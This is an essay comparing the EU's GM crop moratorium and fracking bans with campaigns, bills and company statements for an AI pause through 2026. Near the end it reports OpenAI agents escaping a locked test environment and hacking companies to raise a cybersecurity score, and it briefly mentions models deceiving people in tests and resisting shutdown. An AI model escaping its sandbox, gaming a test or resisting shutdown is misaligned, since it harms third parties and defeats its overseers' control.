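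According to Hansard (1999), lawyers had advised the ministers that they could not formally suspend the existing law. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, a Green, called the result a de facto moratorium that could not legally be called one. The moratorium held because new products no longer had enough votes and the Commission had put applications on hold after research suggested a danger to butterflies. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) noted that the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998.

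Harrison compares six cases and attributes 30–50 percentage points of this outcome to protest, which seems reasonable. The Commission wanted GM crops on the market and its scientific advisers saw no reason for Austria's ban, so approvals would probably have continued without public pressure. But Ciba's maize failed its first vote before the campaign had grown large, which suggests mad cow disease would have made some governments cautious anyway.

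### The trade ruling and the return of gene editing

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that a moratorium existed. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that one had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003 and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also ruled against the national bans because the governments had not based them on adequate risk assessments. Five years earlier, France had won its asbestos case at the WTO with decades of evidence that asbestos kills. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

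Losing the case changed little in the EU, which had already resumed approvals in 2004, starting with a sweet maize. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in 2008, then agreed to suspend its request, and the dispute is still officially pending. Trade law binds governments, so the ruling could not force supermarkets to stock GM food. In 2018 European farmers grew roughly 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

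The restrictions had drawbacks. The Commission warned that "unjustified fears and prejudice" were driving biotechnology companies out of the EU, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. The rules also applied to techniques developed after the EU wrote them. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they covered gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species.

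The EU loosened those rules on 17 June 2026. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories of gene-edited plants. Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like conventional plants, with labels on the seed but not on the food. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and GM labels. Crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law. The Commission says the new rules apply from 17 July 2028 and the old ones cover all gene-edited plants until then.

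Large seed companies had long wanted this approach, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). Campaign groups object that shoppers will not be able to identify category 1 food. Even so, the restrictions campaigners won in the 1990s have lasted more than 25 years, and most still stand.

### What Harrison concluded for AI protest in 2023

In a longer study of the GM campaign, Harrison asked whether protest could bring about a US-led AI pause within about five years. Harrison spent 70–80 hours researching the history of GM crops and another ten researching social movements, and surveyed six historians. Harrison concluded that protesters could win a pause but would find it hard to do so soon.

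Public concern about AI gave some reason for hope, as around 45% of Americans thought it could cause human extinction and more than half supported a pause on some AI development. Small protests had also been enough in the campaign against GM crops. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstration of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s, but a few activists who occupied Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes got plenty of coverage. The main obstacle was a lack of political allies, which Harrison thought outweighed these encouraging signs. Opponents of GM crops had allies in Green parties that were part of several governments, but no party in power wanted an AI pause.

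Several of the study's premises have changed since 2023:

- Harrison judged that AI companies were lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had, but warned that this could change quickly. OpenAI was then worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. Both are now far larger and can afford much more lobbying.
- OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT, so Harrison doubted that lost sales would influence it. AI companies now have much more revenue to lose.
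- The EU's AI Act was still a draft. Now that it is law, member states have little room to set stricter rules for the most capable models, so a government could not easily copy Austria's ban.
- Some elected politicians have since called for a halt to parts of AI development.

Revenue growth makes pressure through business customers more plausible than it was. A bank or software firm that buys AI has a brand to protect, as Tesco did, and could promise not to use models above a certain capability. But a firm that refused a better AI model might fall behind competitors that used it, whereas GM soya gave a supermarket no advantage over its rivals.

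### Winning on a weak scientific case

When a reader complained that Europe had been wrong to regulate GM crops so heavily, Harrison agreed and said the scientific consensus is that they are safe. The campaign therefore won even though most of the relevant experts disagreed with it, so winning an AI pause would not show that the campaigners' fears were correct. Harrison considers concerns about AI more credible than those about GM food, and many AI researchers share them. Judging whether those concerns are correct requires technical evidence about AI, which can't be found in the history of GM crops.

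The case also makes it harder to promise that a moratorium will be temporary. The EU met the condition that the five governments had set in 1999 by adopting new rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed, but the food market stayed largely closed to GM products, even though British opposition had fallen almost to its 1996 level by 2002. Supermarkets had little reason to bring back an ingredient that their customers did not miss. An AI pause would probably be easier to reverse, because developers and many of their customers would be eager for work to resume. But if a pause outlasted the reasons for it, the loss could be much greater than Europe's loss from doing without GM soya.

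## Local and national fracking bans, 2010–2026

European supermarkets could drop GM soya because they could find out which of their products contained it. Gas from thousands of wells mixes in the same pipelines and reaches customers without a brand, so opponents of fracking could not publicly pressure a retailer such as Tesco to drop it, and they fought over land instead.

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Since the early 2000s companies have combined it with wells that turn sideways deep underground, which lets them reach gas trapped in thin layers of shale.

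The company usually leases the site for each well from a landowner. Drilling goes on day and night for about six weeks, and trucks carry water in and waste out along local roads. In the United States, towns generally decide how people may use land, so opponents of fracking could start with their own town board. Nearly two-thirds of New York's towns and cities have fewer than 5,000 residents, and a few dozen determined people can have a lot of influence in a place that size.

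### New York's towns and the Dryden ruling

By 2007 gas companies were leasing land in New York along the Pennsylvania border. In 2008 the legislature made shale wells easier to permit, with hardly any opposition. The governor signed the bill but ordered an environmental review, which people expected to take a year. It took six, partly because opponents kept pressing for more study, and companies could not begin large-scale fracking in the meantime. *Whose backyard and what's at issue* (Dokshin 2016) counts 164 towns and cities that passed a ban or moratorium between March 2010 and July 2013.

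In Dryden, New York, a town of fewer than 15,000 people, residents campaigned for more than two years before the town board voted unanimously to ban fracking in August 2011, according to Earthjustice's *NY Communities Triumph Over Fracking Industry In Precedent-Setting Case*. A gas company sued six weeks later. It relied on a state law that overrode local rules "relating to the regulation of" the oil and gas industries, and argued that the state could not run an energy policy if 932 towns each made their own.

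In June 2014, New York's highest court ruled five to two for Dryden and another town, Middlefield, as JURIST's *New York top court rules towns may ban fracking* (2014) reported. In *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*, Judge Victoria Graffeo distinguished how companies drill, which the state controls, from where they drill, which a town may decide through zoning. An earlier case about gravel mines had already established that a town could use zoning to ban mining entirely. The dissenting judges thought banning a whole industry was plainly a way of regulating it. They had a point, but the majority would not take zoning power away from towns unless the legislature had clearly said so.

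A lower court had already struck out the part of Dryden's ban that cancelled state and federal permits, and Graffeo noted in the ruling that the legislature could remove the towns' power whenever it chose. The ruling's reasoning might let a town refuse a data centre, but not control what a company trains there.

In December 2014 New York State announced its own ban. The health commissioner, Howard Zucker, had reviewed the research and found too much uncertainty about health effects to let fracking go ahead, though he had not found proof of harm. The state asked for evidence of safety first, as Joseph Aub had for leaded petrol in 1925. The environment commissioner, Joe Martens, added that the growing number of town bans had reduced the economic benefit the state could expect. The local campaigns therefore helped win the statewide ban, which the legislature wrote into law in 2020.

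Without the campaign, New York would probably have allowed some fracking. Its legislature had voted for it, and Pennsylvania went ahead with fracking in the same rock formation, the Marcellus Shale. The comparison is imperfect because Pennsylvania had more favourable geology and looser rules.

### What a film contributed

In June 2010, HBO broadcast *Gasland*, a documentary that showed people near gas wells setting fire to their tap water. Activists and local groups then screened it in libraries, schools and small cinemas. In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) tested whether these screenings led to protest and bans. They followed 3,322 cities in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia day by day from July 2010 to May 2013. They counted any gathering to organise opposition as protest, from a street demonstration to a debate in a library.

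Their model estimates how far a screening within five miles multiplied the rate of protest:

protest rate after a screening = usual rate × e^b

Protest was about 45% higher over the two months after a screening (b = 0.375) and about 19% higher over four months (b = 0.171), after which the effect faded. Protest also rose on the day of a screening, but this is less informative because a screening organised by activists could itself count as a protest event.

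Cities with more protest were more likely to pass a ban. Screenings also predicted bans, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for protest. They concluded that the film worked by bringing people together to campaign. That is plausible, but the estimated direct effect of screenings fell by only about a fifth and narrowly missed significance, so the film may also have influenced some councils in other ways.

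Activists may also have shown the film where a ban was already likely. In New York and Pittsburgh, for example, council members organised screenings themselves. But Vasi and colleagues compared similar cities with and without screenings and still found more protest within two months of a screening, so the choice of cities is less likely to explain the rise in protest. The number of non-profit groups of all kinds in a city predicted both protest and bans, while the number of environmental groups predicted neither.

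### Bans near the gas, but not on top of it

Dokshin studied all 994 of New York's towns and cities. He measured how far each was from the nearest of 92 wells that companies had applied to drill, and estimated how distance affected the rate at which towns without a ban adopted one. With d as the distance in miles, his main result was roughly:

rate compared with a town at a proposed well = e^(0.106d − 0.00133d²)

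At 40 miles the formula gives about 8, so a town that far from a proposed well was about eight times as likely to act at any given time as a similar town with one. At 80 miles it falls back to about 1. The formula forces the results into a smooth curve, but towns near proposed wells rarely acted in the raw data either. Only three of the 65 places within ten miles of a proposed well (4.6%) passed a ban or moratorium, compared with 16.5% of all places in the state.

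Residents campaigned for a ban in 245 places and had failed in 81 of them by July 2013. After Dokshin controlled for other differences, campaigns were about as likely to start next to the proposed wells as 40 miles away, but those close to the wells usually lost. Landowners there had formed coalitions to bargain with gas companies over leases, and having a coalition in the county cut the rate of bans by about half.

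In one town where companies had leased over 40% of the land, 95 residents spoke at public hearings, 21 of them in favour of fracking. The typical supporter owned 87 acres and the typical opponent 2.6. Many farmers in the area had plenty of land but little cash, so these landowners were not necessarily rich.

Other research suggests the same. *No Fracking Way* (Cecot, 2019) found that New York towns were most likely to ban fracking where drilling could threaten residents' water and where there was little history of oil and gas. *Frack Yes*, in *Contexts*, describes research on a rural Pennsylvania community that welcomed the industry.

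Bans also spread from one town to the next. Each town that acted raised the rate in the rest of its county by about 12%:

rate = usual rate × 1.12^(number of towns that have already acted)

After five towns had acted, the others were nearly 1.8 times as likely to follow. Town officials could copy a neighbour's legal argument, and the threat of a lawsuit was less frightening when several towns faced it together.

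Party politics mattered more as fracking became better known. In 2010, towns with more Democratic voters were no more likely to act than others. By July 2013, a Democratic vote share about 12 percentage points higher was associated with a 143% higher rate of bans. Nine places passed bans although neither of the two gas-bearing shales lay beneath them. In the town of Covert, supporters of drilling sent postcards warning, "Liberals are coming to Covert!" *Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin 2017), the thesis that includes this study, looked more closely at one town and found that political identity shaped residents' positions more than material interest did.

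Partisan support won the movement more bans, but many were in places with no fracking to stop. That support also made the movement easier to defeat in Republican states.

### Denton and Longmont lose to their states

*Wallach v. Town of Dryden and Local Control of Hydraulic Fracturing* (Hall, 2014) describes the New York ruling as a sign that local governments elsewhere could seriously obstruct the industry. Texas became a test of this within months, when voters in Denton, a university city with more than 200 gas wells inside its limits, approved a ban in November 2014 by about 59% to 41%. The state's oil and gas association sued the next morning.

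In May 2015 the governor of Texas signed a law that stopped cities from banning oil and gas operations. Cities could still regulate matters such as noise and traffic, as long as their rules were "commercially reasonable". Denton repealed its ban in June. Tobacco companies had also used preemption against city smoking rules, but it came much faster in the Texas case.

In Texas, one person can own a house and another the gas beneath it, so many Denton residents lived with the noise and fumes of fracking without receiving royalties. This helps explain why the city banned fracking despite its large gas industry, an apparent exception to the finding that such places don't. The state government, which taxed gas production, had much more to lose from a ban.

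Voters in Longmont, Colorado, approved a fracking ban in 2012, and the industry association sued. The Colorado Supreme Court struck the ban down in May 2016 because it materially impeded the state's interest in developing oil and gas. That test is much easier for a company to meet than the one in New York, where judges had looked for clear words in state law taking power away from towns.

Colorado campaigners then put a measure on the 2018 statewide ballot to keep new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes. Voters rejected it after the industry spent tens of millions of dollars opposing it. The next year a Democratic legislature gave local governments more say over where companies could drill, though it did not restore Longmont's ban.

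### National limits in France and Britain

France banned fracking by law in July 2011, after protests across the south, where companies held exploration permits. Nobody was producing shale gas in France, and nuclear power supplied most of its electricity. French landowners don't own the gas under their land, so there were no landowner coalitions hoping for royalties. A company that lost its permits challenged the law, but the Constitutional Council upheld it in 2013.

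Landowners in England don't own the gas either, but the government supported fracking. When Lancashire's county council refused Cuadrilla permission to frack at Preston New Road in 2015, ministers overruled it. Cuadrilla's fracking then caused earth tremors. In 2019 the regulator concluded that nobody could accurately predict the earthquake risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Labour Declares War on Fracking*, and Boris Johnson's government imposed a moratorium. Liz Truss lifted it in September 2022, and Rishi Sunak restored it within weeks. Campaigners had delayed the industry for years and made it unpopular, which probably made the moratorium easier to impose, but the earthquakes were the immediate reason for it.

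The moratorium is still government policy, not law. The Energy Independence Bill, introduced on 4 November 2026, would end the regulator's power to issue new oil and gas licences, according to Enerdata's *UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* (2026). The government announced the bill's second reading, its first full debate, on 2 December. In June a minister had said that the moratorium would still cover existing licences (Parallel Parliament's *Fracking* (2026)). A later government could therefore lift the moratorium on those licences without a vote in Parliament, as Truss did.

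The moratorium also leaves out smaller operations, because it covers only fracking that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid at each stage, or more than 10,000 in total. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the government* calls this a loophole and points to a recent plan for low-volume fracking in North Yorkshire. The government was reviewing this in January 2026, but by September it had decided not to ban lower-volume fracking, according to Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026).

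Northern Ireland went further on 30 November 2026, when its Assembly passed a bill to end all licensing of onshore oil and gas, as 4ni's *Assembly Backs Onshore Oil And Gas Bill* (2026) reported.

### Who had something to lose

| Place | Industry at the time | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No shale gas production | National ban, 2011 | In force |
| Vermont | No known shale gas | State ban, 2012 | In force |
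| New York | Large-scale fracking not yet permitted | State ban, 2014 | In force |
| Maryland | No shale gas production | State ban, 2017 | In force |
| England | A few test wells | Moratorium, 2019 | In force after a brief repeal |
| Longmont, Colorado | Part of a major oil and gas region | City ban, 2012 | Struck down, 2016 |
| Denton, Texas | More than 200 wells in the city | City ban, 2014 | Cancelled by the state, 2015 |

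The bans that lasted were in places where few people yet depended on shale gas for jobs, royalties or taxes. Denton and Longmont suggest that the most important factor is how much the highest authority with power over the decision would lose from a ban. These are only a few cases, and the places also differed in other ways, including party politics and state constitutions. But Dokshin found a similar pattern among hundreds of towns within one state, which makes coincidence less likely.

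New York is the most encouraging case for campaigners because it gave up gas that companies wanted to extract. It acted before the industry employed many local people or generated much tax revenue. A pause on future AI models would also come before anyone depended on them, but the companies that would build them already employ many people and pay a lot of tax. A state without a frontier AI company could ban training without losing much, but the ban would have little effect. California would risk far more jobs and tax revenue.

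The American gas industry kept growing despite local bans. National production rose from about 21 trillion cubic feet in 2010 to about 38 trillion in 2023. Output from the Marcellus Shale grew nearly 13-fold between January 2007 and March 2015, mostly in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, according to Vasi and colleagues. Much of that growth would have happened whatever New York did, so the bans did not simply push New York's wells across the border. But buyers still had plenty of other gas, and New Yorkers went on heating their homes with gas from Pennsylvania.

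## Campaigns for an AI pause, 2023–2026

Opponents of fracking could start with their own town board, but campaigners for an AI pause have to persuade national governments or the companies themselves. They also began with very few people. Nobody joined Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller at PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). That October PauseAI planned protests in seven places across six countries and advertised them as the largest yet on AI safety (*Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*). Until about spring 2025, its biggest British protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

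### From two protesters to a thousand

| Date | Place | Main organisers | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | PauseAI | Stop companies building the next generation of AI | 2 |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | Company heads should publicly support a pause | About 300 |
| 20 October 2026 | United States | Irreplaceable | Freeze AI development | About two dozen outside OpenAI, with rallies elsewhere |
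| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | A moratorium on advanced AI until it is safe and under democratic control | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI | Hundreds |

Reports of the February march range from 100 people to thousands. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion after the march. The Spectator Australia's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026) reported 100 people at the warm-up rally, before everyone had arrived. Only a volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) mentions thousands, which is almost certainly wrong.

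The figures for the two later London marches are less certain because they come only from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026) calls the December march huge but gives no number.

The American walkout of 20 October was spread much more thinly. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports rallies across "50 U.S. cities and college campuses", a total that may include fewer than 50 cities. If every rally had been the size of the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationally.

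According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the group's British chapter, attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from the February march, that rate gives:

attendance = 300 × 2^(months since February 2026 ÷ 7)

The formula predicts about 720 people for 21 November, so the reported crowd was somewhat larger than the trend. The chapter hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster, which would take another ten doublings, or nearly six years, at the same rate. According to the review, an AI catastrophe could bring out that crowd sooner.

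The movement gained support in September 2026 without a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. There were also many news reports of AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI within days, Foot reports, and campaigners took the warning to Downing Street on 15 September (IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026)). Even if only 20,000 people had signed up, November's crowd would have been one in 20 of them, though many presumably live far from London.

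### What the groups want

PauseAI's British chapter wants a global pause under an international agency, which would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. It also campaigns for smaller measures, such as a British law making developers liable for harm.

Stop the AI Race, an American group, asks for something that sounds easier. It wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined its July march in San Francisco because of this demand. The promise costs a company nothing until its rivals have made it too, which removes the usual excuse that stopping alone would only help competitors. But one refusal is enough to block the pause:

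chance of a pause = (chance that each company agrees)^(number of companies)

If six companies each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all six would agree would be about 26%. Somebody would also have to check that they had stopped. A government could order reluctant companies to stop, at least within its own territory.

Stop AI, a separate San Francisco group with a similar name, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches human abilities. Police have arrested its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office.

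Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug in late 2025. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and debate it, to make legally binding decisions about AI. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call to the December march, lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and data centres but includes no demand for a pause.

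Irreplaceable has the broadest base. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026. It had 18 partner groups for the October walkout, including the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Public Citizen. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* compares the campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. That crowd was about a thousand times larger than any on AI so far. It was also trying to influence governments that owned the weapons, whereas an AI pause would require governments to restrict private companies.

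A broad coalition attracts people who would never march over the risk of extinction. But a government could satisfy many of them with rules on copyright, jobs or water use while companies kept training stronger models. The French government ended the asbestos campaign of the 1970s similarly, with lower dust limits and a ban on spraying. PauseAI's British chapter recognizes this danger and thinks that having its main demand in its name makes the demand harder to weaken.

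The chapter may already have achieved one result, though it is far short of a pause. Google DeepMind had not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter about this. A couple of months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but Google may have changed its practice for other reasons, and it still released the model.

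### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The movement has gained some of the political allies Harrison thought it lacked in 2023. By September 2026 more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing for international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

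The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that does either of these things:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

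Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but this definition also covers AI that only matches it. Current models already beat most people at many tasks, so the definition's scope would depend heavily on how officials interpreted "a broad range".

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already observed models deceiving people in tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but this part, read strictly, could apply to products already on sale.

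The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. This is roughly the opposite of Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol. The department would also monitor frontier AI and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning forced dissolution.

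A weakness of this design is that the pause ends once the department has its rules and reviews in place, and the same department decides how strict they are. An administration friendly to the industry could appoint officials who would quickly write weak rules. The permanent ban would remain, but the same officials would enforce it.

Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Others object to an American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls, but the American pause would take effect whether or not other countries had agreed.

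The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress even before the November elections, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even from company leaders, and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His term runs until January 2029 regardless of the November results, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

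Its main effect before 2029 may be on the next presidential race. Possible Democratic candidates have hurried to publish AI plans. The issue does not divide neatly by party, and Sanders attended a September conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

### Boycotts of AI products

The Nestlé boycott worked partly because shoppers could easily buy another company's chocolate. People can switch chatbots just as easily, but the most capable alternatives come from companies that are also racing to develop more advanced AI.

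QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026, asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first largely because OpenAI's president had donated to a pro-Trump political fund. It grew at the end of February, when OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the American military's supplier of AI for classified systems. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. This figure does not measure the share of users who left. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose to the top of Apple's American app chart the same weekend.

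So the boycott moved customers from one frontier developer to another. It may have made OpenAI more careful about military contracts, but it gave no developer a reason to stop training stronger models. A boycott could support a pause more directly if campaigners spared companies that had made Stop the AI Race's conditional promise. That would give each company a commercial reason to make the promise, though the reward would have to outweigh the advantage of staying uncommitted.

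Consumers are also only part of the market. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which are harder to shame and worry about falling behind competitors. Those businesses' own workers may have more influence over them than outside campaigners do. In 2023, Hollywood writers and actors went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. The studios had brands to protect and a deadline to meet, and could not easily replace everyone at once. National Nurses United could try something similar in hospitals, much as Australian unions refused to handle asbestos.

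These agreements restrict how an employer uses AI, not what the developer trains. Workers at the AI companies are better placed to influence what gets trained. Google dropped out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme using AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* treats this as proof of what coordinated dissent can do. But Maven was only one contract, whereas employees who refused to build frontier models would be rejecting their company's main business.

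City governments are customers too, and in 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. Waging Nonviolence credits the ban to activists who rallied around Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, but police arrested him in January 2020, eight months after the ban.

### Data centres and the power of the states

AI companies cannot train or run large models without data centres. Data centres need land, electricity and often water, and they give neighbours something visible to oppose. Protesters outside OpenAI in October carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". On the weekend of the February march in London, campaigners held several demonstrations around Britain against data centres.

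Many American counties and towns have adopted moratoria on new data centres, typically for six months to a year while they write planning rules. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on new data centres of 20 megawatts or more, to last until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. As with fracking, the promise of local jobs made a ban harder to win. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres.

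A local ban may protect residents from noise or higher electricity bills, but its effect on frontier AI is probably small. A rough estimate is:

average delay = share of planned capacity blocked × time needed to build it elsewhere

If local bans stopped 10% of planned capacity and companies needed 12 months to replace it, new computing power would arrive 1.2 months late on average. Training might slow down by less than that, because a company short of computing power can limit its customers' use before it delays its next model. A national moratorium would have a much larger effect, since companies could not avoid it by building in another county. But it would also restrict ordinary AI services, so PauseAI could no longer argue that a pause takes nothing away from current users.

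Denton's fracking ban lasted about six months before Texas overrode it, and states could do the same to local limits on data centres. Federal politicians have so far concentrated on overriding state laws about AI itself. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to preempt them.

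A president's order cannot cancel a state law, and states have continued to act. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI.

Trump's order also said that the proposed federal law should leave most state rules on data centre infrastructure alone. If Congress did this, states might keep some control over where companies build data centres but lose much of their power over the AI models companies train. New York's highest court divided power over fracking in a similar way.

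### Wide support, few marchers

Polls suggest that the movement's small crowds are not due to a lack of public support. In a 2023 British poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023). In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published an American survey in which 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

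The British question was about a global ban, so it doesn't show that people want their own country to stop alone. The American figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. Neither poll measured how much people would give up for a pause, or whether the issue would change their vote. Both polls were taken before the warnings of September 2026.

PauseAI's British chapter has a theory of how concern will grow. It assumes that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and that these amounts follow a bell curve. As AI improves, the evidence passes more people's thresholds. Moving from three standard deviations below the average to two raises the share of worried people from 0.1% to 2.3%, about 17 times as many. Moving from one standard deviation below the average to the average only triples the share, from 16% to 50%. The growth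 rate would therefore fall well before most people were worried. If the polls are right, a majority already supports strict limits, so the campaign's harder task is to get those people to act.

In a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tried to explain why AI had no mass movement. It named five things that successful movements have: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system open to change. It thought most people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.

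Some of this has changed. September's resignation and warnings acted as a trigger, though a weaker one than Chernobyl or Fukushima because they were mostly predictions. The movement now has allies in Congress and Parliament. Grievances have also multiplied but remain scattered. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren who oppose AI for different reasons. Later Social Change Lab research, which Transformer saw, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but no large AI march has yet made them its main subject.

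The movement remains short of leaders and money, and it depends heavily on a few very committed people. Laiba Rehman put an astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, and Benjamin Schmidt gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). PauseAI's British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in the spring of 2026 it had no funding secured beyond June.

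## AI companies ask for limits and Washington declines, 2026

In the summer of 2026, people with far more money and influence than PauseAI began asking for something that sounded similar. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Days earlier it had filed confidentially to go public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. Within a week its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for compulsory tests of dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

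On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training.

### From a staff statement to a draft law

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 1,134 people had signed by the end of that day, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The total later reached 1,386.

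The signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". The workers do not seem to have been rebelling against management, since Amodei also signed and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

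Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Altman agreed within hours.

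President Trump responded on 29 September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord created no legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so nobody can enforce it, just as nobody could enforce the promise Ethyl made about leaded petrol in 1925. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

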